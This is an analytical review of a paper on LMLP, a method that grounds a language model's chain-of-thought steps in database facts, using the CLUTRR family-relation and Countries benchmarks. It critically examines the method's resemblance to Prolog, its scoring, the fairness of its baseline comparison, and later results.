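# Hanlin Zhang and coauthors on checking language models' reasoning steps with symbolic logic

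## The question, the authors and the paired data sets

Language models often do better on problems with several steps when they write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers usually get models to do this by including solved examples, called demonstrations, in the prompt for them to imitate. The written steps look checkable, but a test that scores only the final answer ignores them, and a model can give a right answer after wrong steps.

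Suppose a model is asked how Katherine is related to Joseph, who is her brother. The model writes that Joseph's mother is Ruth, that Ruth's niece is Katherine, and that Katherine is therefore Joseph's sister. The answer is correct, but the reasoning contains two mistakes. Katherine is Ruth's daughter, not her niece, and the conclusion would not follow even if she were Ruth's niece, because that would make her Joseph's cousin. A person spots these mistakes quickly, but a program would first need to extract the relations from the prose and identify whom each pronoun refers to, and it would need rules for combining family relations.

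Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Step-by-Step Reasoning through Symbolic Verification*, addressed the difficulty by choosing problems whose facts a program can look up. They built two data sets that pair questions in ordinary language with the same questions in logical notation. They then compared chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes the whole chain at once, with their own method, LMLP ("language models as logic programmers"), which maps each step the model writes to a fact in a database. They wanted to know which way of representing facts and examples would help make each step correct, and how prose explanations compare with symbolic ones in prompts. The data sets also test whether models fail on problems longer than the examples they have seen, as language models tend to do.

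### Facts, rules and backward chaining

A fact, in this setting, is a statement with a subject, a relation and an object. (Joseph, brother, Henry) means that Joseph's brother is Henry. A knowledge base is the stored set of facts from which a proof may draw. A rule is a general statement that some relations together imply another, such as "a brother's sister is a sister". Zhang and colleagues use this rule as their running example and write it in first-order logic:

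Sister(A, C) ← Brother(A, B) ∧ Sister(B, C)

The arrow means "if", the wedge means "and", and the letters stand for any people. C is A's sister if A has a brother B and B has a sister C. One instance of the rule is that Nancy is George's sister because George's brother is Dale and Dale's sister is Nancy.

The programming language Prolog proves statements by backward chaining, which starts from the goal and works back to the facts. To prove that Joseph's sister is Katherine, Prolog searches for a rule whose conclusion has the right form, finds the one above, and sets A to Joseph and C to Katherine. The rule's two conditions then become goals, so Prolog searches for some B who is Joseph's brother and whose sister is Katherine. If the knowledge base holds (Joseph, brother, Henry) and (Henry, sister, Katherine), setting B to Henry completes the proof. If another brother is listed first and has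 no sister Katherine on record, Prolog abandons that branch and tries the next brother. When a condition matches no stored fact, Prolog looks for a rule that concludes it and repeats the procedure, so a proof can grow to any length.

The proof about Joseph has two hops. A hop is one relation in the chain that links the two people in the question. A program can check such a proof in two ways. It can look up each fact in the knowledge base, which would catch the false statement about Ruth's niece. It can also test whether a rule permits the conclusion, which would catch the invalid inference from "mother's niece" to "sister".

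### The authors and the change of title

The paper has four authors. Hanlin Zhang is listed under Carnegie Mellon University, and Yi-Fan Zhang under MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. Li Erran Li is at Amazon's cloud division but did the work outside that job. Eric Xing has posts at both universities and at the company Petuum.

Hanlin Zhang took a master's degree in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, then became a doctoral student at Harvard under the computer scientist Sham Kakade, according to a biography in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Mastering Efficiency in AI Training*. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Hanlin Zhang* page, Zhang names learning through reasoning as a research interest related to AI safety, and asks how language could usefully incline models towards sound reasoning. The publications listed on dblp's *Hanlin Zhang 0002* include another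 paper on logical reasoning, from 2023, which combines language models with differentiable symbolic programs, as well as work on a benchmark of ethical behaviour in games and on the limits of watermarking model output. Zhang has more recently worked on scaling. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate the benchmark accuracy developers can expect from a given amount of training computation.

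Zhang, Zhang and colleagues first presented their paper on symbolic verification as a poster at a 2022 workshop of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. It was then titled *The Impact of Symbolic Representations on In-context Learning for Few-shot Reasoning*, with Hanlin Zhang as first author, and they posted a preprint under the same title that December. The final version, *Evaluating Step-by-Step Reasoning through Symbolic Verification*, lists Yi-Fan Zhang first. It appeared in June 2024 in the *Findings* volume of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. The code they released still carries the 2022 title.

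Both abstracts begin by observing that language models reason well when given explanations, yet the tasks in question look better suited to symbolic programs. In the 2022 abstract, the contribution is LMLP itself, which Zhang and colleagues call a "model", and the aim is to understand in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. The 2024 abstract puts the paired data sets first and LMLP second, and it twice uses the word "verification", which is absent from the earlier abstract. It also mentions only deductive settings, where the rules are given, while the 2022 abstract includes inductive ones, where the reasoner has to infer them. The later abstract replaces a general claim of "much better efficiency and length generalization" with a figure, more than 25% higher accuracy than chain of thought on questions longer than the demonstrations.

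The concluding remarks show the original emphasis. They describe prompting language models with logical demonstrations, getting "plausible explanations" from them and grounding GPT in a knowledge base, but they do not mention verification. In the later framing, Zhang and colleagues argue that symbolic explanations are easy to verify and that checking against a knowledge base helps filter out incorrect reasoning paths. Most of the experiments stayed the same, apart from the language model named for the chain-of-thought baseline. The new title therefore mainly reflects a new interpretation of the existing method, LMLP. Because LMLP had always turned each step into a database entry, the authors could present it as a form of checking without rebuilding it.

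### CLUTRR-LP: family stories and their facts

The larger part of the evidence comes from CLUTRR-LP, which Zhang and colleagues derived from CLUTRR, a benchmark of family stories that Koustuv Sinha and colleagues published in 2019. Behind every CLUTRR story lies a small graph with people as its nodes and family relations as its edges. The story mentions some of the relations, and the question concerns one that it leaves out. Because each story corresponds to a known graph, the authors could keep the facts identical in the prose and symbolic versions. One of their examples looks like this:

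| | Prose version | Symbolic version |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What is the relationship between Ashley and Nicholas? | (Ashley, son, Nicholas) |
| Background | Ashley sends her daughter Lillian to wash before dinner; Lillian calls her brother Nicholas to ask how he is after surgery. | (Ashley, daughter, Lillian)<br>(Lillian, brother, Nicholas) |
| Solution | Ashley's daughter is Lillian, and Lillian's brother is Nicholas, so Nicholas is Ashley's son. | A task line with the goal, that Nicholas is Ashley's son, then two numbered steps, one for each of the facts above |

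The two versions contain the same facts but set slightly different tasks. In the prose version, the model has to find the word "son". In the symbolic version, "son" is already part of the question, and the model has to find a path of facts that supports it. The prose version is harder in this respect, and the model also has to extract the relations from a story that describes other things, such as dinners and operations. The symbolic version is harder in another respect, because LMLP has to pick its facts from a large common pool, whereas a chain-of-thought prompt includes the story that belongs to the question.

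CLUTRR comes in nine subsets, with stories of two to ten hops. Zhang and colleagues used the stories of two to four hops as demonstrations and those of five to ten hops as questions, so every question has more hops than any example the model sees. For LMLP, they turned each short story into a list with a task line and numbered steps, as in the table. For chain of thought, they kept the story and wrote out the same path in sentences.

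In the easier setting, the knowledge base holds only the facts from stories of the same length as the question. The default setting adds 5,210 facts from the two- to four-hop stories, and none of these facts helps answer any question.

| Hops in the question | Relevant facts | Total with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 251 | 5,461 |
| 6 | 222 | 5,432 |
| 7 | 275 | 5,485 |
| 8 | 279 | 5,489 |
| 9 | 285 | 5,495 |
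| 10 | 304 | 5,514 |

So about 95% of the default knowledge base is noise. The 251 relevant facts cover the whole set of questions, and a single five-hop question needs only a few of them.

The distractors are harder to avoid than random statements would be, because the same first names recur in unrelated families. Zhang and colleagues give the example of William, whose brother is Steve in one of the short stories and whose uncle is Steve in a five-hop story. Both facts are in the default knowledge base and look much alike, and choosing the wrong one spoils the proof. The facts don't record which family they came from, so a chain can pass from one William to another even when every statement in it is in the database.

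The demonstrations also have a weakness. The authors turn a solved example into a rule by replacing the names with letters, which does not guarantee that the rule holds for other families. One demonstration in their appendix derives "Hugh's father is James" from three steps: Hugh's son is Bobby, Bobby's mother is David, and David's father is James. In the usual sense of these words, James is Hugh's father-in-law. It is also odd that the mother is called David. This makes no difference to a logic program, which treats names as bare labels, but a language model has learned from ordinary text that David is usually a man's name. Even rules that look sound assume simple families. For example, the rule that a daughter's brother is a son can fail if he is a half-brother or stepbrother.

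### Countries-LP: places and their neighbours

The second data set, Countries-LP, comes from a 2015 collection by Guillaume Bouchard, Sameer Singh and Theo Trouillon. It is simpler, with only two relations, "located in" and "neighbour of", which hold between countries, subregions and regions. A typical question is whether Palau is in Oceania, and the proof is that Palau is in Micronesia and Micronesia is in Oceania. There is no story to read, and in the example that Zhang and colleagues print, the prose version is only the question.

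The collection has three tasks of increasing difficulty, S1, S2 and S3, each with its own training facts. The authors used those facts directly as the knowledge base and the original test items as questions. Countries comes without worked proofs to use as demonstrations, so they trained CTP, a neural theorem prover that Pasquale Minervini and colleagues had introduced in 2020, and ran it on every training fact. CTP scores each candidate proof, and the authors kept the highest-scoring one. This gave them 924 sample proofs for S1, 906 for S2 and 705 for S3.

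A high score from a trained prover does not make a proof valid. One of the patterns among the demonstrations is only a rule of thumb: if A is a neighbour of B, and B is located in C, then A is located in C. The rule correctly places Uruguay in South America because it borders Argentina, but it would also place Papua New Guinea, which belongs to Oceania, in Asia because it borders Indonesia, a country usually counted as part of Asia.

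## How the method builds a proof, and what its checks establish

LMLP uses two language models and retrains neither. The planning model, GPT-2 Large by default, writes candidate steps as ordinary sentences. The translation model, by default the sentence encoder Sentence-RoBERTa-Large, compares those sentences with the facts in the knowledge base. LMLP starts from the first person or place in the goal and adds one stored fact at a time until it reaches the second.

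### From a goal to a chain of facts

Take the goal that Joseph's sister is Katherine. The program first picks a demonstration whose conclusion has the same relation, such as the one in which Nancy is George's sister. The prompt then contains the rule in letters, the same rule with George, Dale and Nancy filled in, and the goal as a new task line. From there, the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues print runs in a loop:

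1. The planning model continues the prompt ten times. It samples its words at random from the likely ones, so the ten sentences can differ.
2. The program collects every stored fact whose subject is the current person, who is Joseph at the start. If it finds none, the attempt ends.
3. The translation model converts the ten sentences and the collected facts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that tend to point in similar directions when sentences have similar meanings. For each sentence, the program finds the fact with the closest embedding.
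4. The program takes the best of these ten matches and appends the stored fact to the prompt as the next step. It discards the sentence that the planning model wrote.
5. If the fact ends with Katherine, the program stops. Otherwise the person at the end of the fact becomes the current person, and the loop starts again, up to a fixed number of steps.

The printed algorithm leaves out the change of current person in the last step, but the paper's text supplies it by requiring each fact to begin with the person or place where the previous one ended.

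The measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings u and v, it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the dot product, and the denominator is the product of the two lengths. The value is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If T(x) is the embedding of a sentence x, x₁ to x₁₀ are the sampled sentences, and F(e) is the set of stored facts about the current person e, the next step is the fact f in F(e) with the largest value of

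max over i = 1, …, 10 of cos(T(xᵢ), T(f))

This formula has no minimum score. If the planning model writes "Joseph's brother is Peter" and the database holds no such fact, the program substitutes the nearest fact about Joseph, perhaps "Joseph's brother is Henry", and continues as if the model had written that. Even if all ten sentences are nonsense, some fact about Joseph will have the highest score and enter the chain. If the database holds only one fact about Joseph, the planning model has no influence on the step. LMLP therefore keeps unsupported statements out of the chain, but it does not record how often the model produced them.

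### What LMLP takes from Language Planner

The idea of replacing free text with the nearest permitted item comes from Language Planner, which Wenlong Huang and colleagues introduced in 2022 to get action plans for embodied agents from language models. Language Planner restricts a model's output to actions the agent can carry out. Zhang and colleagues use the same mechanism with database facts instead of actions.

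Zhang and coauthors also changed how the demonstration is chosen, so that LMLP matches the relation in the new task. Language Planner picks the demonstration whose task line is most similar to the new task, and with family relations the similarity often lies in the names. For the goal "Patricia's uncle is Donald", Language Planner retrieved a demonstration about David's nephew Don, which is little help in finding an uncle.

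The other change is that the facts must connect. Without this requirement, Language Planner answered the goal "Jon's grandfather is Daniel" with three statements that mention Daniel but not Jon: James's grandmother is Mary, Dorothy's mother is Mary, and Mary's husband is Daniel.

### How far the method resembles Prolog

In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues describe LMLP as "recovering Prolog's backward chaining algorithm". LMLP does resemble Prolog at the start, since both begin with a goal and look for a rule whose conclusion has the same relation as the goal. In the example about Joseph, they would also visit the same people in the same order, from Joseph to Henry to Katherine.

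LMLP is less like Prolog in how it applies a rule. A Prolog proof has to satisfy the rule's conditions, whereas LMLP only includes the rule as text in the prompt. This makes some continuations more likely, but the program never checks whether the relation in a chosen fact matches the next relation in the rule.

In some of the paper's examples, the chain doesn't follow the rule in the prompt. For the goal that Kazakhstan is in Asia, one prompt contained a rule with three "located in" steps. The resulting chain instead took six neighbour steps, through Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan, Afghanistan, China, India and Nepal, and used "located in" only once, to get from Nepal to Asia. Another prompt contained a rule that began with two neighbour steps, but the resulting chain had none. It stated only that Kazakhstan is in Central Asia and that Central Asia is in Asia. Both prompts gave the rule with letters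 in place of names and no worked example, which Zhang and colleagues found works poorly. A full demonstration steers the model better, but the program still doesn't enforce the rule.

LMLP also cannot undo a step. When the goal was to prove that Donald's nephew is Gilbert, one prompt demonstrated the obvious route, through a brother and then the brother's son. LMLP chose Donald's brother James. It then moved to James's grandson Johnson, Johnson's father Hugh and Hugh's brother Wesley, and never reached Gilbert. Prolog would have backtracked from James to Donald.

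LMLP has an optional setting, its closest equivalent to backtracking, that tries several demonstrations for the same goal. Each attempt starts from the beginning, and the goal counts as proved if any attempt reaches the target. With a different demonstration, LMLP did get from Donald to Gilbert, through Donald's son, the son's grandfather, the grandfather's son Samuel and Samuel's son.

This looseness partly explains why the method can handle questions longer than its demonstrations. A program that followed a single demonstration exactly would run out of steps. Prolog would apply further rules, each of which justifies its own conclusion. LMLP instead keeps adding facts until the target appears, so it can build a long chain without establishing what relation the chain implies. Stricter imitation would not fully solve this, because some demonstrations are invalid, such as the one that concludes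 a man's father-in-law is his father.

Zhang and colleagues also credit their symbolic inputs with separating logic from control. In the distinction computer scientist Robert Kowalski drew in 1979, logic determines what follows from a set of statements, and control determines how a program searches for it. A language model could safely supply the control for a Prolog prover by suggesting which fact or rule to try first, since a bad suggestion would only waste time. LMLP relies on the model and the similarity measure for more than search order. They select the facts, and no separate logical component checks whether those facts prove the goal. The procedure therefore resembles a guided walk through a network of facts more than backward chaining.

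### Two ways to score a chain

For several tests of LMLP's settings, Zhang and colleagues used an automatic score that they call "proven accuracy" or "success rate". It measures endpoint success. Suppose the goal is (s, p, o) and LMLP produces the chain

(s, r₁, e₁), (e₁, r₂, e₂), …, (eₙ₋₁, rₙ, eₙ)

The chain succeeds if it ends with the right person or place (eₙ = o). The score doesn't depend on the relations r₁ to rₙ or on p, the relation the chain is supposed to prove. A chain from Richard to Donald would therefore succeed whether the goal was that Donald is Richard's father, uncle or cousin. The experiments also contain no false goals, which a sound checker should reject, because the goals come from the benchmarks' correct answers.

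The comparison with chain of thought instead uses human-judged correctness, which, unlike endpoint success, takes the relations into account. Five participants were asked two yes-or-no questions: whether a path was "plausible to human commonsense" and whether the target relation "can be induced from it". Zhang and colleagues report that the five gave almost the same answers, but they include no figure for the agreement.

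The wording also leaves room for judgement, because a reader can induce a plausible conclusion from a path that doesn't strictly imply it. One annotator might accept that the son of someone's grandmother is that person's father, because fathers are sons of grandmothers, while another might object that uncles are too.

### Stored facts, connected steps and valid conclusions

In a sound proof of a family relation from a database, each step is a stored fact, each step begins where the last one ended, and the relations together imply the target relation. LMLP guarantees that the steps are stored facts by replacing each sentence the language model writes with one, and that they connect by considering only facts about the current person or place. It doesn't test whether the relations together imply the target relation.

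The chains below come from the paper. All of them end with the target person or place.

| Goal and method | Chain | Do the steps connect? | Does the goal follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jon's grandfather is Daniel (Language Planner) | James's grandmother is Mary; Dorothy's mother is Mary; Mary's husband is Daniel | No | No |
| James's niece is Mary (LMLP variant that picks a demonstration by name) | James's daughter is Mary | Yes | No, Mary would be his daughter |
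| Irene's father is Milton (LMLP) | Irene's grandfather is Jose; Jose's mother is Mary; Mary's husband is Milton | Yes | No, Milton would normally be her great-grandfather |
| Richard's father is Donald (LMLP with two demonstrations) | Richard's grandmother is Elizabeth; Elizabeth's son is Donald | Yes | No, Donald could be his father or his uncle |
| Charles's aunt is Margaret (LMLP) | Charles's sister is Nadia; Nadia's aunt is Margaret | Yes | Yes, if Charles and Nadia have the same parents |

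The chain about Richard is the most instructive failure because its conclusion happens to be correct. Both facts in the chain would still be true if Elizabeth had a daughter, who was Richard's mother, and a son called Donald, but Donald would then be Richard's uncle. The chain would need one more fact to rule this out.

With a single demonstration in the prompt, LMLP reached the same goal by a better chain: Richard's mother is Maria, and Maria's husband is Donald. Donald could still be a stepfather, but this chain excludes the ordinary case of an uncle. The weaker chain imitated two demonstrations that had the same defect. Both ended with a person's child's grandfather, who could be either the person's father or father-in-law.

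The rule of thumb about neighbouring countries is no more reliable in a longer chain. Besides the chain for Kazakhstan, Zhang and colleagues give one that places Sudan in Africa through the Central African Republic, Chad, South Sudan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Republic of the Congo. But a chain of the same kind could place Sudan in Asia, because Sudan also borders Egypt, Egypt borders Israel, and Israel is usually counted as part of Asia.

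The printed chain for Sudan also wrongly states that Chad and South Sudan share a border. The mistake probably comes from the database, since LMLP can use only facts stored there. Looking up a statement confirms that the database contains it, but not that it is true.

In the table, James has a daughter called Mary, but in the goal Mary is his niece. This may be because first names recur and the two statements concern different families. Requiring the steps to connect does not prevent such a mix-up.

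### The showcased proof about Margaret

To show LMLP's advantage over chain of thought, Zhang and colleagues compare the two methods' answers to a question about Margaret and Charles. The chain-of-thought model received a long story about their family and replied with a string of people who do not appear in it, beginning with a mother called Nancy, and never reached Margaret. LMLP answered in two steps, first that Charles's sister is Nadia and then that Nadia's aunt is Margaret.

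The inference is reasonable, but LMLP followed the rule in the prompt for one step and then took a shortcut. That rule finds an aunt through a sister, the sister's mother and the mother's sister.

The shortcut is the problem with the comparison, because the story never states that Margaret is Nadia's aunt. A reader has to infer it from a chain of relations: Nadia's father is James, James's daughter is Mabel, Mabel's mother is Ellen, Ellen's sister is Constance, Constance's mother is Elsie, and Elsie's daughter is Margaret. If Mabel and Nadia have the same mother, Margaret is Nadia's aunt. The question about Charles requires almost the same reasoning, since he is also a child of James. LMLP used a fact that contained nearly the whole answer, while the baseline had to combine six relations from the story.

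Zhang and colleagues don't explain where this fact came from. In their released code, the command for the family experiment takes a single file of facts, so the fact may come from another story about the same family. Or it may come from an unrelated family with its own Nadia and Margaret, in which case the proof combines facts about two different Nadias and reaches the right answer by luck.

The example illustrates a benefit of LMLP, which could not have added an invented relative such as Nancy to its chain unless the database listed her. The example is weaker evidence that LMLP reasons better, because the two methods did not have the same information.

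### When the family relation is ambiguous

Checking whether the target relation follows requires an agreed set of rules for families. CLUTRR has such a set, which its developers present as the basis of an "ideal simple kinship world" on the code page *Compositional Language Understanding with Text-based Relational Reasoning*. Each rule combines two relations into a single third one, even where real families may allow several.

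In *Less but Sufficient*, Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026) examined how often this matters in 4,361 CLUTRR questions with chains of two to eight facts. In about 47% of them, the chain contains a combination whose official answer also has a step-family or in-law reading. The combinations are a grandparent's child, an uncle's or aunt's child, a child's spouse and a grandchild's spouse. The chain from Richard to Elizabeth to Donald follows the first pattern.

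That leaves 2,307 questions, but many of these rely on inferring that two people are siblings because they share a parent, which overlooks half-siblings. When Jwa and colleagues excluded those as well, only 330 questions remained, each with a chain of just two facts. The LMLP experiments use questions of five to ten hops. If these resemble the questions in this sample, hardly any of their official answers would hold in every possible family.

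This also complicates the human judgements. Two annotators could reasonably disagree about the same chain if one had simple families in mind and the other considered all possible families. Zhang and colleagues do not say which standard their annotators applied.

A program with CLUTRR's rules would not settle every case as a person would, either. Jwa and colleagues built a check, which LMLP lacks, that accepts a chain only if the rules reduce its relations to a single one. They note that passing this check on CLUTRR shows agreement with the benchmark's rules rather than with real kinship. They also found that the rules omit some combinations, including the uncle of a sibling. The aunt of a sibling is missing too, because the rules treat uncle and aunt as the male and female forms of one relation. A program that applied these rules to the two facts about Charles and Nadia could not conclude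 that Margaret is his aunt, although most people would.

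## What the experiments found

On CLUTRR-LP questions of five to ten hops, annotators accepted 13.0% of the chain-of-thought answers and 32.8% of LMLP's proofs. LMLP's score rose to 38.1% when Zhang and colleagues put the worked example before the rule in letters instead of after it in the prompt. They also ran both methods on two newer models with about seven billion parameters each, Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-7B. The table gives the scores as percentages.

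| Hops | Chain of thought | LMLP | LMLP, reversed | Mistral, chain of thought | Mistral, LMLP | LLaMA2, chain of thought | LLaMA2, LMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.3 | 33.0 | 37.3 | 30.8 | 50.3 | 27.2 | 48.2 |
| 6 | 13.7 | 24.8 | 30.5 | 27.6 | 51.8 | 25.4 | 48.7 |
| 7 | 10.3 | 25.8 | 37.4 | 23.1 | 47.3 | 23.6 | 47.2 |
| 8 | 15.1 | 35.6 | 35.6 | 22.5 | 51.8 | 21.0 | 53.2 |
| 9 | 9.1 | 29.8 | 35.5 | 11.4 | 47.2 | 13.5 | 40.2 |
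| 10 | 12.3 | 47.5 | 52.5 | 12.2 | 47.4 | 13.1 | 49.9 |
| Average | 13.0 | 32.8 | 38.1 | 21.3 | 49.3 | 20.6 | 47.9 |

In the published abstract, Zhang and colleagues claim "more than 25% higher accuracy" than chain of thought. If they mean percentage points, the default version of LMLP falls short, with a lead of 19.8 points. The lead is 25.2 points with the reversed prompt, 28.0 with Mistral-7B, and 27.3 with LLaMA2-7B. If they mean relative improvement, every version far exceeds 25%, because even the default score is two and a half times the baseline.

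### Which model the baseline used

Zhang and colleagues also say in the abstract that LMLP wins "even with smaller model sizes". That claim depends on which model produced the baseline scores. In the 2022 version, they name GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) as the baseline model, which is much larger than the GPT-2 Large that plans LMLP's steps. In the 2024 version, a table comparing models lists the same six chain-of-thought scores, identical to the last digit, under GPT-2, so one of the two labels must be wrong.

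If the baseline was GPT-3, LMLP beat a far larger model. If it was GPT-2, the comparison doesn't test the effect of model size, and the baseline was weak from the start, since models as small as GPT-2 gained little from writing out their reasoning. Some of the printed failures look more like GPT-2, though a few odd answers can't establish which model was used. In one story, William is the brother of Nora's father, and the question is how William and Nora are related. The baseline answered that Nora has two brothers, one of them William, and that only William knows about Nora's pregnancy.

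The runs with Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-7B avoid this problem because Zhang and colleagues ran both methods on each model, but for the same reason they can't support the claim about smaller models. It is unclear how these runs were scored. The comparison repeats the hand-judged scores from the main one, but it isn't on the list of comparisons that annotators judged. Zhang and colleagues scored their other tests of LMLP by endpoint success, which requires only that the chain reach the right person. If they did so here, LMLP's scores of nearly 50% are too high.

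### Longer questions

With the newer models, chain of thought did much worse on longer questions. Mistral-7B fell from 30.8% at five hops to 12.2% at ten with chain of thought, but stayed between 47% and 52% with LMLP. This is the paper's best evidence that LMLP works on questions longer than its demonstrations.

A ten-hop question does not always need a ten-step proof, however. LMLP may find a shorter route through the database, as it did for Charles and Margaret. In the main comparison, LMLP and its versions with a random demonstration (39.3%) and with none (28.7%) all got their highest scores on the ten-hop questions, which should have been the hardest if length were the main difficulty. Perhaps the database had more short routes for those questions, but the scores do not separate long proofs from shortcuts.

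### Where the gain comes from

Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of LMLP with different demonstrations, again with human judges. Every method below except chain of thought chooses its steps from the database.

| Version | CLUTRR-LP, average % | Countries-LP, average % |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Language Planner | 13.9 | 76.4 |
| LMLP, no demonstration | 19.6 | 75.0 |
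| LMLP, rule in letters only | 19.3 | 64.6 |
| LMLP, demonstration about the same person or place | 20.2 | 77.1 |
| LMLP, random demonstration | 26.7 | 64.2 |
| LMLP, demonstration with the same relation (default) | 32.8 | 75.0 |
| LMLP, default with the order reversed | 38.1 | 80.6 |

On the family questions, LMLP's lead over chain of thought grows in steps of similar size. Without any demonstration, LMLP is 6.7 points ahead. A random demonstration adds 7.0 points, one with the right relation adds another 6.1, and the reversed order adds 5.4. Restricting the model to stored facts therefore accounts for only about a third of the default version's lead. This estimate is rough because the chain-of-thought prompts did include a demonstration and may have gone to a different model.

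The worked example matters more than the rule. A rule written with letters instead of names did no better than an empty prompt. A demonstration about the same person helped very little, and Zhang and colleagues explain that the model tends to copy the demonstration's first step, as in the failed proof that Mary is James's niece. Even a random demonstration helped more, probably because it shows what a proof looks like.

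The connection requirement also seems to matter. Language Planner, which lacks it, scored about six points below the version of LMLP that chooses demonstrations in much the same way, by name.

This pattern disappears on Countries-LP. LMLP scored 75.0% both with a matching demonstration and with none, and Language Planner did slightly better. Judging by the printed scores, each task probably had only about 24 questions, so each question is worth about four points and small differences mean little. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that simple variants do as well as LMLP on S1, the easiest task, but argue that LMLP is better on the harder ones. LMLP did score higher with a demonstration than without one on S3 (83.3% against 72.9%), but it scored lower on S2 (62.5% against 66.7%).

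Every version that used the database beat chain of thought on Countries-LP by more than 30 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to building the path step by step. A simpler explanation is that LMLP could look up a country's location in the database, while with chain of thought the model was apparently given only the question in prose and had to rely on geography learned in training.

### Distractors and repeated attempts

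To test whether LMLP did well only because its database was small, Zhang and colleagues added up to 5,000 irrelevant facts in stages and measured endpoint success. The score generally fell as the database grew, but it was still above 38% when more than 95% of the facts were irrelevant.

The test is milder than that percentage suggests, because a new fact can mislead LMLP only if it concerns someone with the same first name as the current person. Some distractors may even raise the score, since a fact about a second William adds new routes to the target, and endpoint success counts any route that reaches it.

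Distractors can still hurt much newer models. Jwa and colleagues gave seven language models either all the facts of a CLUTRR story or a smaller selection. On the 2,307 questions without a step-family or in-law reading, six models were 3.2 to 6.1 points more accurate with the selection, and the seventh was 0.6 points less accurate.

The highest scores in the LMLP paper come from its optional setting with several attempts, each with a different demonstration. These are averages of endpoint success:

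| Attempts per question | CLUTRR-LP, % | Countries-LP, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.7 | 65.3 |
| 3 | 74.7 | 91.7 |
| 5 | 81.4 | 95.8 |
| 10 | 98.6 | 100.0 |

LMLP gets the same score for one success in ten attempts as for ten successes, so extra attempts can raise its score but never lower it. They also give it more chances to reach the right person through reasoning that doesn't prove the answer. Chain of thought did not get comparable extra attempts in the main comparison.

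The improvement from five attempts to ten is also hard to explain by the extra attempts alone. On the five-hop questions, 21.6% remained unsolved after five attempts. If the next five attempts had the same chances of success, at least 0.216 × 0.216, or 4.7%, should have remained unsolved after ten. The share would be larger if some questions were harder than others, as they surely are. Yet with ten attempts, LMLP solved every question of five to nine hops. The runs with ten attempts may have differed in some other way, such as the number of steps allowed.

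With one attempt, endpoint success on CLUTRR-LP is 45.7%, and human-judged correctness is 32.8%. If both scores come from the same run, annotators rejected more than a quarter of the chains that reached the right person. But the scores may come from different runs. Zhang and colleagues do not state which database they used for the repeated attempts, and on Countries-LP the order is reversed, with 75.0% judged correct and only 65.3% reaching the target. That could not happen within one run, because a chain that never reaches the target can't prove the goal. The comparison supports the view that endpoint success is too lenient, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

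### How fair the comparison is

Zhang and colleagues argue that the set-up put LMLP at a disadvantage. They point out that its models are small and were trained on ordinary prose rather than databases. In their view, the chain-of-thought explanations, which come from the stories, also contain clearer information than LMLP's logic rules. LMLP also had to pick its facts from a database that was mostly noise.

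However, LMLP is given the relation that chain of thought has to find, and uses it to choose a demonstration. Chain of thought can't have its demonstration chosen that way, because the relation is the answer. Using a random demonstration makes the comparison fairer and reduces LMLP's lead from 19.8 points to 13.7, though LMLP's task line still includes the relation.

LMLP also receives clean facts, while chain of thought has to extract them from a story. The experiments do not include a baseline that writes its chain freely from the clean facts, so they do not show how much of the gap comes from having to extract facts from the story.

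The human scorers were also sometimes lenient with chain of thought. Zhang and colleagues show two baseline answers as correct, one of which is about how Harold is related to Tracy. In the story, Harold and Shantel have a son called Louis, and Shantel is the grandmother of Tracy's son. The model wrote that Tracy's mother is Shantel, that Tracy's father is Harold, and that the relation is therefore "father". The second step already states the conclusion, and the first doesn't follow from the story, because Shantel could just as well be Tracy's mother-in-law.

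Because the experiments included no false goals, they also don't show how often LMLP would "prove" something untrue. In a related test, Jwa and colleagues removed facts needed to answer some simple CLUTRR questions. Their three largest models declined to answer, but the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B and EXAONE-3.5-7.8B still answered 68% and 64% of these questions.

### The explanation and the stated limits

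Zhang and colleagues argue that LMLP did better because working one step at a time makes each task easier and because the database rules out most wrong continuations. The results fit this explanation, but they can't show how much each part contributes, because every version that worked step by step also used the database.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no theory of why the method works and that they tested it only on synthetic data. They call the results a proof of concept that might not carry over to more complex reasoning. They also lacked the access and computing power to test the largest models of the time, such as Google's PaLM.

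### How newer models do on CLUTRR

Much stronger models still have trouble with long family stories. In *Reason Popper-ly*, Chen and Ma (2026) tested five models on CLUTRR stories of two to ten hops. The models had to read the story and choose one of 21 relations, so the task was closer to the chain-of-thought task in the LMLP paper than to LMLP's own. Chen and Ma compared three arrangements. In the first, the model reasoned alone. In the second, it only extracted the facts, and a program combined them by fixed rules. In the third, the model wrote a chain of thought, and a program corrected any step that broke a rule before the model went on.

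| Model and arrangement | 2–3 hops, % | 4–5 hops, % | 6–7 hops, % | 8–10 hops, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 89 | 78 | 68 | 60 |
| GPT-5.4, program combines the facts | 93 | 80 | 72 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4, program corrects steps | 93 | 85 | 80 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 87 | 74 | 65 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, program combines the facts | 89 | 76 | 71 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, program corrects steps | 90 | 80 | 73 | 71 |

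The three small models gained more. On the longest stories, corrections raised Gemma-4 E4B from 14% to 63%, Qwen-3.5 4B from 19% to 62% and LLaMA-3.2 3B from 19% to 42%.

The mistakes also differ from the ones LMLP prevents. Invented facts made up at most 2% of the errors the program found in any model. About three quarters of the errors by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were failures to reverse a relation, for example to infer from "Mildred is Gerald's daughter" that "Gerald is Mildred's father". A database lookup like LMLP's would prevent few of these errors, because the model starts from correct facts but combines them incorrectly.

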